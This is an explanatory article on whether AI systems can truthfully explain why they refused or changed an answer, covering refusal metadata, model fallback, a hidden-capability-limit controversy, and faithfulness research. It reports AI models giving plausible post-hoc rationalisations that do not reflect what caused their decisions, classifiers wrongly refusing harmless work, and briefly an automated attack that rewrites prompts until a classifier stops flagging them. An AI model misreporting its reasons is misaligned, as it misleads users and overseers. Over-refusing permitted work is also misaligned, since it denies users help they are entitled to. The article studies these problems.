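# Recorded reasons and rationalisation after the fact: can an AI system explain why it refused a request or changed an answer?

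## What does it mean to give the reason for an AI decision?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why the system produced one output and not another. People ask for one most often when a system refuses a request or changes an answer. Users want to know what to change in their request, and developers want to know whether the system made a mistake.

The reason for a decision was fairly easy to find in early AI systems. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, followed rules that its programmers had written by hand, and it could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such rules to list. They learn from enormous amounts of text and store what they learn as billions of numbers, and nobody wrote the step that leads to a particular refusal. They can also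 write fluent English about anything, including themselves, so a user who asks for a reason will nearly always get one, but it may not describe what produced the refusal.

### One refusal, three answers

Suppose a user asks an AI system for a network scanning script that tries every address in a range and lists the machines that respond. Administrators run such scans to find forgotten machines on their own networks, while intruders use them to look for a way into other people's. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for users of the company's Codex coding tool, includes high-scale scanning among the techniques used for both defence and attack.

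Suppose a user asks why the system refused their request or gave a reduced answer, such as a general account of how scanning works and a script that checks only their own machine. The reduced answer is a modification, meaning that the system answers but changes the request, the answer or the model that serves it.

An answer could come from a decision record, the data that the system stored about this one decision. Here the record gives the request's intent class, the system's label for its apparent purpose or risk area, as "cyber". It also lists one active constraint, a rule that limited how the system could respond to the request. Under this rule, the system could not help with high-risk security work for users whom the company had not vetted. Both entries have real counterparts. Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, *Refusals and fallback*, includes a sample refusal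 with the category "cyber". In July 2026, Anthropic's support page *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described a roughly similar constraint. It separated prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from "high risk dual use", which the safeguards blocked unless the user had obtained an exemption for defensive work.

The model may also have written a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. It might have written there that the user never said whose network this was, that an intrusion was possible, and that it would provide the narrower script.

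The user can also ask the model why it refused. The model then writes a self-report, its own statement about why it did something. It might write that scanning without permission can be illegal and that it wanted to keep the user out of trouble. This is a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the decision. The legal point is sensible enough, but nothing so far shows that it played any part in the refusal.

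### What happens between the request and the refusal

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next step. The model produces a refusal the same way it produces a recipe. Training has made the words of a refusal likely after certain kinds of request.

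A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while processing a request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an account of the company's filters for harmful content, describes them as intermediate computations that are normally "used, then discarded". According to the same account, patterns in them can mark a request as harmful before the model has formulated any response. Activations are therefore about as close as anyone can get to the decision as it happens.

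A classifier does a narrower job. It sorts an input into one of a fixed set of categories, or gives it a score, and the operator sets the score that triggers an action. The input may be the text of a conversation or, for classifiers that researchers call probes, the activations of the model generating the replies.

Companies combine these parts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a safety statement that preceded the release of its Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers at the level of the whole system, and offline detection. The system card, or safety report, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models describes the mechanism in more detail. For higher-risk uses of the Sol and Terra models, activation classifiers run while the model writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful content, the system pauses delivery to the user, and a separate check either blocks the answer or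 lets it resume. A fast topical classifier also checks every conversation, but only to determine whether the content concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. Flagged content goes to a "safety reasoner", a specially trained model that places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

A component of this sort is a gate. It is separate from the answering model, and its output decides whether a request proceeds. Gates matter for the user with the network scan because the model that answers the "why?" may not be the component that refused. In the sample refusal that Anthropic documents, the model has produced no output, so there is no chain of thought to consult.

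A reduced answer can also come from a different model. Developers who use Claude can have a declined request passed to another Claude model, and for about an hour afterwards the service may send later turns of the same conversation straight to that second model. A user who then asks why the first model declined gets a reply from a model that took no part in declining. OpenAI described a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which automated monitors sent suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker security skills. If the scanning script came out worse for that reason, the cause was the change of model, and the replacement could write an honest-sounding account of its script without mentioning that change.

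### Cause, justification and persuasion

"Why did the system refuse?" can be a question about what caused the refusal, what rule would justify it, or what the listener would find convincing. In ordinary speech, people don't separate these questions. This is mostly harmless, because in a well-run institution the rule that justifies a decision is often also what caused it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Its example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister, however, might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still favour the tax, but it would not be her motivating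 reason.

A rule against helping intruders would justify refusing the network scan, just as the obesity argument would justify the tax. But the model may instead have responded to something cruder, such as the word "scan" next to a range of addresses. Finding a good rule that fits the decision doesn't show which of the two caused it. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person can take themselves to have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them, so the reason they acted on must be the one that caused the action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, someone who vacuums early in the morning knows that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Both are reasons to vacuum now, but the person may be moved by only one. We can apply this point to a language model without deciding whether it has motives,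 by asking which of its states produced the output.

The same article adds explanatory reasons, which explain an action without necessarily favouring it or having motivated the agent. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful, so the killing is explained by his belief and not by any infidelity. Something similar happens when a classifier mislabels a request. Anthropic states that harmless security work can trigger the "cyber" category. If the user was an administrator checking an office network, a planned attack cannot explain the refusal, because there was no such plan. That the classifier labelled the request as cyber may be the whole explanation.

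### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They consider a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to describe a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because it learned from ones that do, but nothing ties them to what the model did. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning.

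Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, since raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They argue that better performance by users does not show that an explanation is accurate either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

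The explanations that language models give of their own outputs are very plausible. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, attribute this partly to training that rewards coherent, helpful text and partly to the models' tendency to agree with the user. They doubt that such explanations are faithful, mainly because a model writes them by the same process as any other text, without access to information about how it produced the earlier output. A rationalisation is an explanation composed after a decision to make it look reasonable, without tracking its cause. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes the pattern as a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator. Wang is writing about models that explain human choices, but the description applies almost literally when a gate blocks a request and a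 chat model then talks about the block.

Lack of access makes a model's post-hoc explanations unreliable, but they can still be right, especially when the model that refused rereads the same request and repeats much of the same computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other models could better predict what a given model would do when they had that model's explanations of its own behaviour. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best-performing ones they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong. This is evidence that self-reports carry real information, but the result is an average and doesn't show whether the explanation of a particular refusal is accurate.

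Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model can give a wrong answer and still accurately describe how it reached it. If the system reports that it refused because it took a range of addresses as a sign of an attack, the administrator may think the reason is silly, but it could still be the true one, and the developer would want to know it.

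### Whose intent the record describes

An intent class of "cyber" in a decision record is an output of the system, though it can be misread as a finding about the user. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do with other software, sets aside the user's mental state, which nobody can observe, and distinguishes three kinds of intent that a server can store. Expressed intent is the request as the user stated it. Inferred intent is a classifier's or parser's interpretation of that request. Authorised intent is the part of the inferred request that remains after the system applies its policies. For the network scan, the expressed intent is a script that covers a range of addresses, the inferred intent might be reconnaissance or routine administration, and the authorised intent might be the script for a single machine that the user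 received.

An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and using other programs, can also give a declared intent, which is a statement, made before it acts, of what it is trying to do and why. *EPISTEME* (2026) sets out a design for coding agents in which the model must fill in two extra fields to run a command, one for the type of act and one for the reason. The harness, the software that carries out the model's commands, rejects a badly formed declaration. Otherwise it runs the command, compares the working files before and after, and stores the declaration with the effects it observed and any mismatch it found. This check can catch an agent that declares an inspection and then changes files. It is much less able to test the stated reason, because a command can do exactly what the agent declared and still have had a different cause.

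### When a recorded reason explains a decision

A recorded reason explains a decision if it existed before the decision and changing the reason would have changed the outcome.

The timing requirement rules out a label that software attaches after the refusal, for filing. The dependence requirement is Davidson's point again. A rule can be in the system's instructions well before the request arrives and contribute nothing, so some component must have used the recorded item in reaching the decision. We can test the last requirement by keeping the request the same, replacing "cyber" with a harmless label, and checking whether the system produces the full script. If it still refuses, the label was not what blocked the script, though this conclusion is less clear if the system has two gates, either of which would have blocked the request.

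In the network scan case, the stored label "cyber" meets the standard if a gate read it and blocked the request because of it. A chain of thought meets the timing requirement because it comes before the decision, but the other two requirements still have to be shown. The self-report came after the decision and so played no part in it, but it can still be a true explanation if what it describes was there beforehand and made the difference.

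## What do current systems record when they refuse a request or change an answer?

The sample refusal with the category "cyber" comes from Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude models. If the administrator in the network scan case is using such a program, the refusal goes to the program first, and its developer decides how much of it the administrator sees. The response is short, and two fields contain nearly all the information it gives the developer about the decision.

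### The fields of a Claude refusal

Every response has a `stop_reason`, which gives the reason the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values, most of them routine, such as `end_turn` when the model has finished and `max_tokens` when it has reached a length limit. When a safety classifier blocks a request, the value is `refusal`, which is the outcome in the decision record. The response still carries HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, so a developer who monitors only errors will miss refusals. In a batch job, a refused item is also marked "succeeded".

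The reason is in `stop_details`. This field contains a category, which serves as the intent class, and a sentence of explanation. Anthropic documents five categories:

| Category | Requests it covers | Charged if refused before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Could enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploit development | No |
| `bio` | Could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
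| `frontier_llm` | Could help to develop competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Fall under another area of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger any of these categories except `reasoning_extraction`. The billing column gives a rough idea of where this happens most. Anthropic charges for early refusals to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale, but only in categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. `cyber` isn't one of them, so an administrator who sees this label has some reason to suspect a mistake.

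The `reasoning_extraction` category affects anyone who wants an AI system to explain itself. A developer might add a "trace" field to a program's output and instruct the model to write its full reasoning there. Anthropic lists almost exactly this instruction as a common cause of refusals. The developer can still ask the model for a self-report, such as a short explanation, the evidence behind a result or a list of the actions it took, and can turn on a setting that returns a summary of its reasoning.

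Anthropic tells developers to show people the explanation in `stop_details` but not to write code that depends on its wording, which is not stable. The wording for `cyber` has changed since June, when the sample in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) mentioned "violative cyber content" and Anthropic's usage policy. The current sample reads "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Neither sample describes the particular request. Judging by these samples, an administrator who reads the explanation learns only the category.

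Some refusals fit no named category. For these, the category and the explanation are both null, meaning that no value is recorded. Anthropic describes null as a normal and permanent value here, so a reason will not be added later.

Developers used to get refusals without even a category. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* documentation from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 shows a refusal with only a stop reason and says that no further message comes with it. By June 2026 there were three categories (`cyber`, `bio` and `reasoning_extraction`), and the other two came later.

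The documented fields include no classifier score or threshold, so a developer can't tell a clear case from a marginal one. The sample response has no timestamp. It also doesn't identify the rule that was applied. `cyber` is a policy area, and the administrator would have to look elsewhere to find the active constraint against high-risk security work for unvetted users.

The response also doesn't identify the text that triggered the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can cause a block. An earlier part of the conversation can also cause one. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructs developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a refusal, or the refusals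 will continue. Suppose the administrator's program had fetched a web page containing attack code just before the request for the scan. The response would still contain only `cyber`, and the administrator would probably blame the word "scan".

### Classifier blocks and the model's own refusals

A Claude model can also refuse a request that no classifier has blocked. According to Anthropic's current documentation, this kind of refusal arrives as a standard text response, while a classifier block has the stop reason `refusal` and a request that fails input or copyright checks produces an error code.

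A developer can therefore recognise a classifier block, but the model's own refusal has no marker or category and ends like any other reply. To detect it, the developer has to read the text or have another program read it. The only reason on record is whatever reason the model gave in its reply, which is a self-report.

Anthropic's guidance on this has been inconsistent. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both appear as `refusal`, and that the category shows which classifier acted. If that were still true, a refusal with a null category could have come from a classifier or the model. The later documentation should probably take precedence, since it addresses the question directly and covers newer models. But according to it, Anthropic is still consolidating its refusal handling around this one stop reason, so the separation may not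 last. The separation is already less clear in Managed Agents, an Anthropic product in which agents work through sessions, where a refused turn can carry the ordinary stop reason `end_turn`. The developer also has to check `stop_details`, which can be null.

How to interpret published refusal rates also depends on whether a gate or a model refused. *RefusalBench* gave the same biological research prompts to 19 frontier models in May 2026 and found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for models accessed through Anthropic's API, although the estimate is imprecise (roughly 6 to 78 times, after allowing for similarity between answers from the same model). Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals (99.8%) had the same adjudicated reason code, `safety_policy`. *RefusalBench* attributes the higher odds to the access path rather than the model's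 weights. This is consistent with a gate producing most of the refusals. The uniform reason code is limited evidence of a gate, because a model trained on a single policy might also refuse in a uniform way.

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines how often models refuse harmful requests with how often they answer harmless ones. The firm, which tests AI models, distinguishes refusals at the API from refusals by the model. It needs this distinction because it tested proprietary models through their makers' own services, where a classifier can intervene, but ran open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines without safety classifiers. All the open-weight models' refusals therefore came from the models themselves. A classifier may account for much of a proprietary model's score, and a company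 that licensed the model without the classifier would not get the same behaviour.

### Block reasons from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Other large providers record different parts of the decision. The details below are those of their interfaces in 2025.

OpenAI has made the model's own refusals easier to detect than Anthropic has. In 2024 it added a separate `refusal` field for them, alongside a feature that forces answers into a fixed format. A program could detect a refusal by checking whether the field was empty, without interpreting any prose. The field contained the model's own text, not a category. If a content filter cut an answer short, the response ended with the finish reason `content_filter`, which showed that the answer had been filtered but did not identify the policy area.

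Google's Gemini interface returned more detail. A blocked prompt came back with a block reason such as `SAFETY`, `BLOCKLIST` or `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, and a blocked answer had a similar finish reason. Google also returned safety ratings for categories such as harassment and dangerous content, which rated the probability of harm, not its severity, on a four-step scale from negligible to high. For some categories, developers could choose the rating at which the interface blocked a request. An administrator who saw "dangerous content: medium" would know that the scan was a borderline case, and the developer would know which setting to change.

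Microsoft ran its own filter around the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the response gave a severity level and recorded whether the filter had acted. Azure rejected a blocked prompt with an error, which would show up in ordinary error monitoring, unlike a Claude refusal. If the filter was down or too slow, the request went through unfiltered and the response included an error recording that. None of the four categories covers hacking, so a refusal of the network scan on Azure would most likely have come from the model, in prose.

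### When another model answers

A reduced answer is harder to notice than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. The modification Anthropic documents most fully is switching to a different model. Its apps do this automatically by default. Developers have to opt in, either by naming up to three fallback models or by letting Anthropic choose one based on the refusal category.

Suppose the administrator's program sends the scan to Claude Fable 5, a classifier blocks it as `cyber`, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers. The response lists Opus 4.8 as the model and `end_turn` as the stop reason. Its `stop_details` field, which normally holds the reason for a refusal, is null because the request was eventually answered. The reason is instead in a fallback block at the start of the answer, which lists the model that declined, the model that took over and a trigger with the category `cyber`. The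 trigger seems to be a recent addition. In the samples that Bricken and colleagues published in June, the block had the two model names but no reason.

A third trace is in the usage data, where a list called `usage.iterations` records the model and the number of tokens for every attempt so that developers can check their bills.

If the classifier acts partway through an answer, the result depends on whether the developer is streaming the text, which means receiving words as the model writes them. With streaming, the first model's partial text stays and the second model continues from it, with a fallback block between the two parts. Without streaming, Anthropic drops the partial text and the second model starts again. The result then looks the same as if the classifier had acted before any output, and only the token count of the first attempt shows that Fable 5 had begun to answer.

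Later turns of the conversation leave even less evidence. Suppose the administrator next asks for help sorting the scan results into a table. The service has stored which model answered last time, along with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the conversation so far, so the new request can skip Fable 5 and avoid an attempt that would probably fail again. Anthropic adds no fallback block because no model declined this turn. A developer can still work out what happened, because the model field contains Opus 4.8 and the usage list has a `fallback_message` entry but no entry for Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend the usage list as the reliable way to check which model answered.

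But the list doesn't include the reason. A weaker model produced the table because of a label on a different message, and that label is recorded only in the earlier response. A developer who stores responses without linking them into conversations can't recover the reason.

Capacity can also determine whether the user gets an answer. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the service returns the original refusal with the category `cyber`, even though the same request would have been answered at a quieter time. An extra field, `recommended_model`, indicates that this has happened and contains the name of a model to retry. The category is accurate, but it doesn't record that the user got no answer because the fallback model lacked capacity.

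Anthropic's apps show users a notice that the model has switched and label the answer with the model that wrote it. The app then stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation and they can edit the message. Anthropic always blocks requests to extract the model's reasoning rather than switching models.

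### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

All of these traces exist because Anthropic decided to provide them. In June 2026, it released a model with one kind of modification that left no trace visible to the user.

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a few vetted partners, but adds safeguards for general use. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's output to train another). Requests in these areas would go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users each time.

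The 319-page system card described a fourth area that the announcement left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, reproduces the passage in full. Anthropic had added limits on requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as work on the pipelines that train large models or the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests less effectively, without a switch to another model or any notice.

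Anthropic listed three possible methods. It could modify the prompt, so that the model received a different request from the one the user wrote. It could use steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and expected little other effect on the model's behaviour.

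Anthropic had published the policy but planned to hide each application of it. A researcher who got a disappointing answer would have had no notice or fallback block to check, and asking the model would hardly have helped. If Anthropic had rewritten the prompt, the model would not have received the researcher's original.

Anthropic said in the system card that it set the limits because it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also stop the people most willing to break those terms.

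The reasons for hiding the limits came out only afterwards, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

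The point about probing has some force. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites an automated attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites a prompt according to whether the classifier flags it. An attacker can see which attempts failed when the block is visible, but a slightly worse answer is much harder to score. But the essay also raises the question of why, if hiding works so well, Anthropic did not hide its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where misuse seems more dangerous. Anthropic's statement doesn't really settle this. Speed of release explains why it hid one safeguard, but it had built visible ones for the other areas in time for the same launch.

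Critics objected to the limits and to the secrecy, often in the same post. Goldman (2026) collected several reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the episode strengthened the case that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". These complaints are about who gets to use the model, and making the limits visible does not address them.

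The researcher Nathan Lambert focused on the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He thought Anthropic was within its rights to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it hadn't used the same sort of classifier for AI research. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* similarly argues that Anthropic's reasons for the restriction were legitimate but its silence was a serious mistake.

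*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes the most practical objections. Complaints about visible filters blocking harmless work had helped Anthropic make its earlier filters more precise, but users cannot report a false positive they cannot see. The hidden limits could also have spread to more kinds of request without anyone outside the company noticing. AI safety researchers could not tell whether their own work counted as frontier development, and some hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. That uncertainty suggests that 0.03% was the wrong number to look at, because even if the limits affected very few requests, everyone working near the boundary had to wonder whether the limits had caused each weak answer.

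Anthropic changed the policy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* pointed out that the restriction itself stayed. On 11 June, Anthropic recorded the change in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026), whose passage on frontier development now describes an ordinary classifier with a fallback.

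Making the safeguards visible had a drawback, because Anthropic expected the new classifiers to flag more harmless requests. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader said the answer was good and that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that users can infer little from an answer's quality about which model produced it. Fable 5's filters were already strict in the areas where they had always been visible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a downgrade in launch week after the question "What is protein?"

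Requests of this kind now get the category `frontier_llm`, which Anthropic has justified in at least three ways. The developer documentation refers to Anthropic's commercial terms, which restrict the development of competing models. The system card emphasises the pace of AI development and rivals with weaker safeguards. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, a spokesperson added national security concerns, such as foreign adversaries using Claude to optimise their chips. All three justifications may be sincere, but a developer who receives `frontier_llm` knows only which classifier acted. Someone optimising a chip in a friendly country might reasonably want to know which of these concerns their request raised.

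### Recording the rule that decided

A record can be more exact when a system decides by written rules. A policy engine is a program that checks a request against such rules and returns a verdict. The engine for Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, also returns the policies that determined the verdict.

Suppose an agent must get authorization from Cedar before it runs the administrator's scan. It submits a request that specifies the requester, action, resource and context. Policy A permits staff to run diagnostic tools, and policy B forbids unvetted users to scan more than one machine. Both match the request. In Cedar, a matching prohibition always overrides a permission, so the engine denies the request and returns policy B's identifier. It omits policy A's because that policy did not determine the result. If the company vets the administrator, policy B no longer matches, so Cedar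 allows the scan and returns policy A's identifier.

If no policy matches, Cedar denies the request and the list of determining policies is empty. This looks like the null in a Claude refusal, but it is more informative, since an empty list with a denial means that nobody had written a permission covering the request. (Developers need to check the accompanying list of errors too. Cedar skips a policy that it cannot evaluate, so if B had relied on a missing piece of data, A alone would have decided and the scan would have gone ahead.)

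Another engine, Open Policy Agent, can log each decision with its input, its result, the time and the version of the policies in force. An auditor can then rerun the input through the same policies and check whether the result matches.

Neither engine can check whether its input is correct. If policy B applied to requests with the intent class "cyber", and a classifier wrongly gave a request that label, Cedar would still correctly return B. The approach also covers only decisions written as rules, which excludes refusals that a model learned in training. Whether the listed policy caused the denial is a separate question.

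### Proposals for declared intent and signed refusals

Some proposals would extend such records to AI agents across different companies. They include Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. One proposal would have an agent declare its intent before each action, and another would have systems issue a signed record of each refusal. The drafts are individual submissions, not standards. Anyone can submit one, publication implies no endorsement, and a draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

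An agent that must state its purpose before scanning a network can't make one up after somebody complains about the scan, but it can still declare a false one. The declaration is still only a self-report unless it is checked against the effects of the agent's actions, as in *EPISTEME*.

A digital signature lets an outsider confirm who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. This would help if the administrator and the provider disagreed over whether the label was "cyber" at the time of the refusal, but it would not show whether the recorded reason was true.

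A provider can make missing records easier to detect by recording each request on arrival, before it makes a decision, and then recording exactly one outcome for it. A request without an outcome then stands out, but this method can't reveal a request that was never recorded on arrival. Anthropic recommends a similar, simple check in which developers log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and set an alert on the difference between the two counts.

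Even if Anthropic had kept a perfect log of refusals, it would not have shown the hidden limits in Fable 5, because the model would not have refused the requests they affected. To cover such cases, the provider also has to log each time it rewrites a prompt, steers the model or changes its weights for a particular request, since no one else can.

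## When is a recorded reason the real cause of a decision?

Even a complete log would not show whether the reasons in it had caused anything. Three designs can all produce the same log line, with the intent class "cyber" next to the outcome "refused". Editing the label while keeping the request fixed has a different effect in each design.

### A gate that acts on the label

Suppose the administrator's request for a scanning script reaches a gate, where a classifier gives it a score of, say, 0.83. Because this is above the operator's threshold of 0.80, software writes the label "cyber". A rule stops requests with that label if they come from unvetted users, so the answering model never receives this one.

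If someone changes the label to "none" before the rule reads it, the request goes through and the model writes the script. If an unvetted user asks for a soup recipe and someone changes the label on that request to "cyber", the gate refuses it. The label is a real cause here because the rule has no access to the request itself, so the request can affect the gate only through the label.

The edit has to change the copy of the label that the rule reads. Changing the log afterwards doesn't affect the decision, and the log is good evidence of what the rule read only if the software writes both copies from the same value. The rule may instead act on the score of 0.83, while the software adds the word "cyber" for human readers. Editing the word would then leave the decision unchanged, even though the score behind it caused the refusal. The word still fairly summarises the cause, as long as the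 software always derives it from the score.

### A model that writes a label and then acts

Suppose instead that there is no gate, and the model is asked to classify each request before answering it. The model reads the administrator's request and writes "intent: cyber". It then writes either a refusal or a script, with both the request and the label as input.

If we change the label to "routine administration" and let the model continue, it might write the script. It might also refuse, because the request can still influence the answer directly.

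In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on tasks where a model fills in a structure, such as a checklist, before giving its decision. They chose tasks where the structure fully determines the right decision. In one, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking rubric items true or false, and the grade is their weighted sum. If the researchers flip an item, only one new grade is correct, so they can tell whether the model followed the edit.

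They ran twelve open-weight models on four such tasks. For each model, they measured how often its decision matched its own structure, and how often it matched both before and after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the second rate was about 20 percentage points lower on average.

The largest model, a version of Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters, had the largest drop. It had to write out the values of a short program's variables step by step, then predict the program's output. Its prediction matched its own steps in 74% of cases, but it also followed a changed value in only 16%. The program was still in view, and Somov and colleagues think capable models worked out the answer directly from it. On the chemistry task, where the rubric determines the grade and is hard to do without, the strongest models lost only 6 to 13 points.

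Edits that introduced an error were generally more effective at changing a decision than edits that corrected one. This is unfortunate for the administrator, who wants the model to act on the correction when someone fixes a wrong label.

When the model had to pass its structure to an external program that computed the decision, the gap fell below three points in most configurations. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of calculating in text, though on the programming task they conclude that the models were bypassing their written steps. An external program removes both problems, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed. The result does show that a designer can get much closer to the reliability of a gate by having a program, rather than the model, compute the final decision.

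Stronger instructions were a poor substitute. When the prompt described the structure as the most authoritative evidence, the rate at which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed edits rose from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task but fell from 31% to 21% on a fact-checking task. Training the same model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the chemistry figure to 73%. On fact-checking, the training made the model much more accurate and increased the share of decisions that matched its own checklist from 72% to 93%, but the model followed edits no better than before. A log from that model would look excellent because nearly every decision would match its stated reasons.

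None of these tasks involved refusals, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the percentages may not carry over to a current frontier model that labels a network scan. But when such a model labels a request and then refuses it, the agreement between label and refusal is probably still weak evidence that the label influenced the refusal.

### A label that another process adds afterwards

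In the last design, the model refuses the scan without any label. A separate program later reads the request and the refusal, chooses "cyber" from a list and stores it in a log. Changing this label has no effect on the refusal, or on the model's response if we run the request again, because the model never reads the log.

Such labels can still match the refusals closely. The logging program and the model may both respond to the words "scan" and "range of addresses", or the program may read the refusal first and then choose the category that fits it best. Wang calls the second kind of program an "outcome-conditioned rationale generator" and lists it among the weaker alternatives that researchers should rule out before they credit a model with explaining a decision. A timestamp on the label would help show which came first, but a log that stores the label and outcome in one row may record only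 one time for both.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) shows how such explanations can arise as a side effect of ordinary software. In its experiments, groups of AI agents acted as security analysts. Most experiments used twelve agents, all running the same small Llama model. The agents met in pairs, and each had to escalate or dismiss an alert about a large data transfer. Some runs included adversaries that always dismissed it. The researchers wanted to know how far the adversaries could sway the honest agents, and whether letting agents read one another's reasons helped.

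The prompt asked the model for an answer, followed by a reason in one short sentence. The software then chose between the two actions at random, weighted by the model's probabilities after an adjustment, instead of using the answer the model wrote. If dismissal had a probability of 55%, the software would choose escalation 45% of the time, including cases where the model had just written a sentence in favour of dismissal.

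When the sentence contradicted the action, the software discarded it. If another agent was due to read it, the software asked the model for a new sentence that fitted the action, though it often ended up with none. Across both kinds of run, honest agents made 144,356 decisions:

| | Reasons visible to other agents | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by honest agents | 92,874 | 51,482 |
| Original reason contradicted the action | 27.2% | 3.3% |
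| Model wrote a new reason to fit | 11.0% | 0% |
| No reason left | 16.2% | 3.3% |

In the runs with visible reasons, about 73% of decisions kept their original sentence. Of the non-empty reasons that reached another agent, roughly 13% were replacements. Magistrali and Shani call the replacements "post hoc justifications" and warn that even an original reason is not evidence of the model's internal reasoning. The model wrote the original reason after its answer, and a random draw then settled the action. An accurate explanation of a close decision would have to include the draw, which none of the sentences could do.

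Every reason in the agents' memories agreed with its action, because the software had removed the disagreements. In the raw outputs, more than a quarter of the reasons supported the opposite action. A developer who removes such disagreements from a decision record destroys the best available evidence that its reasons are unreliable.

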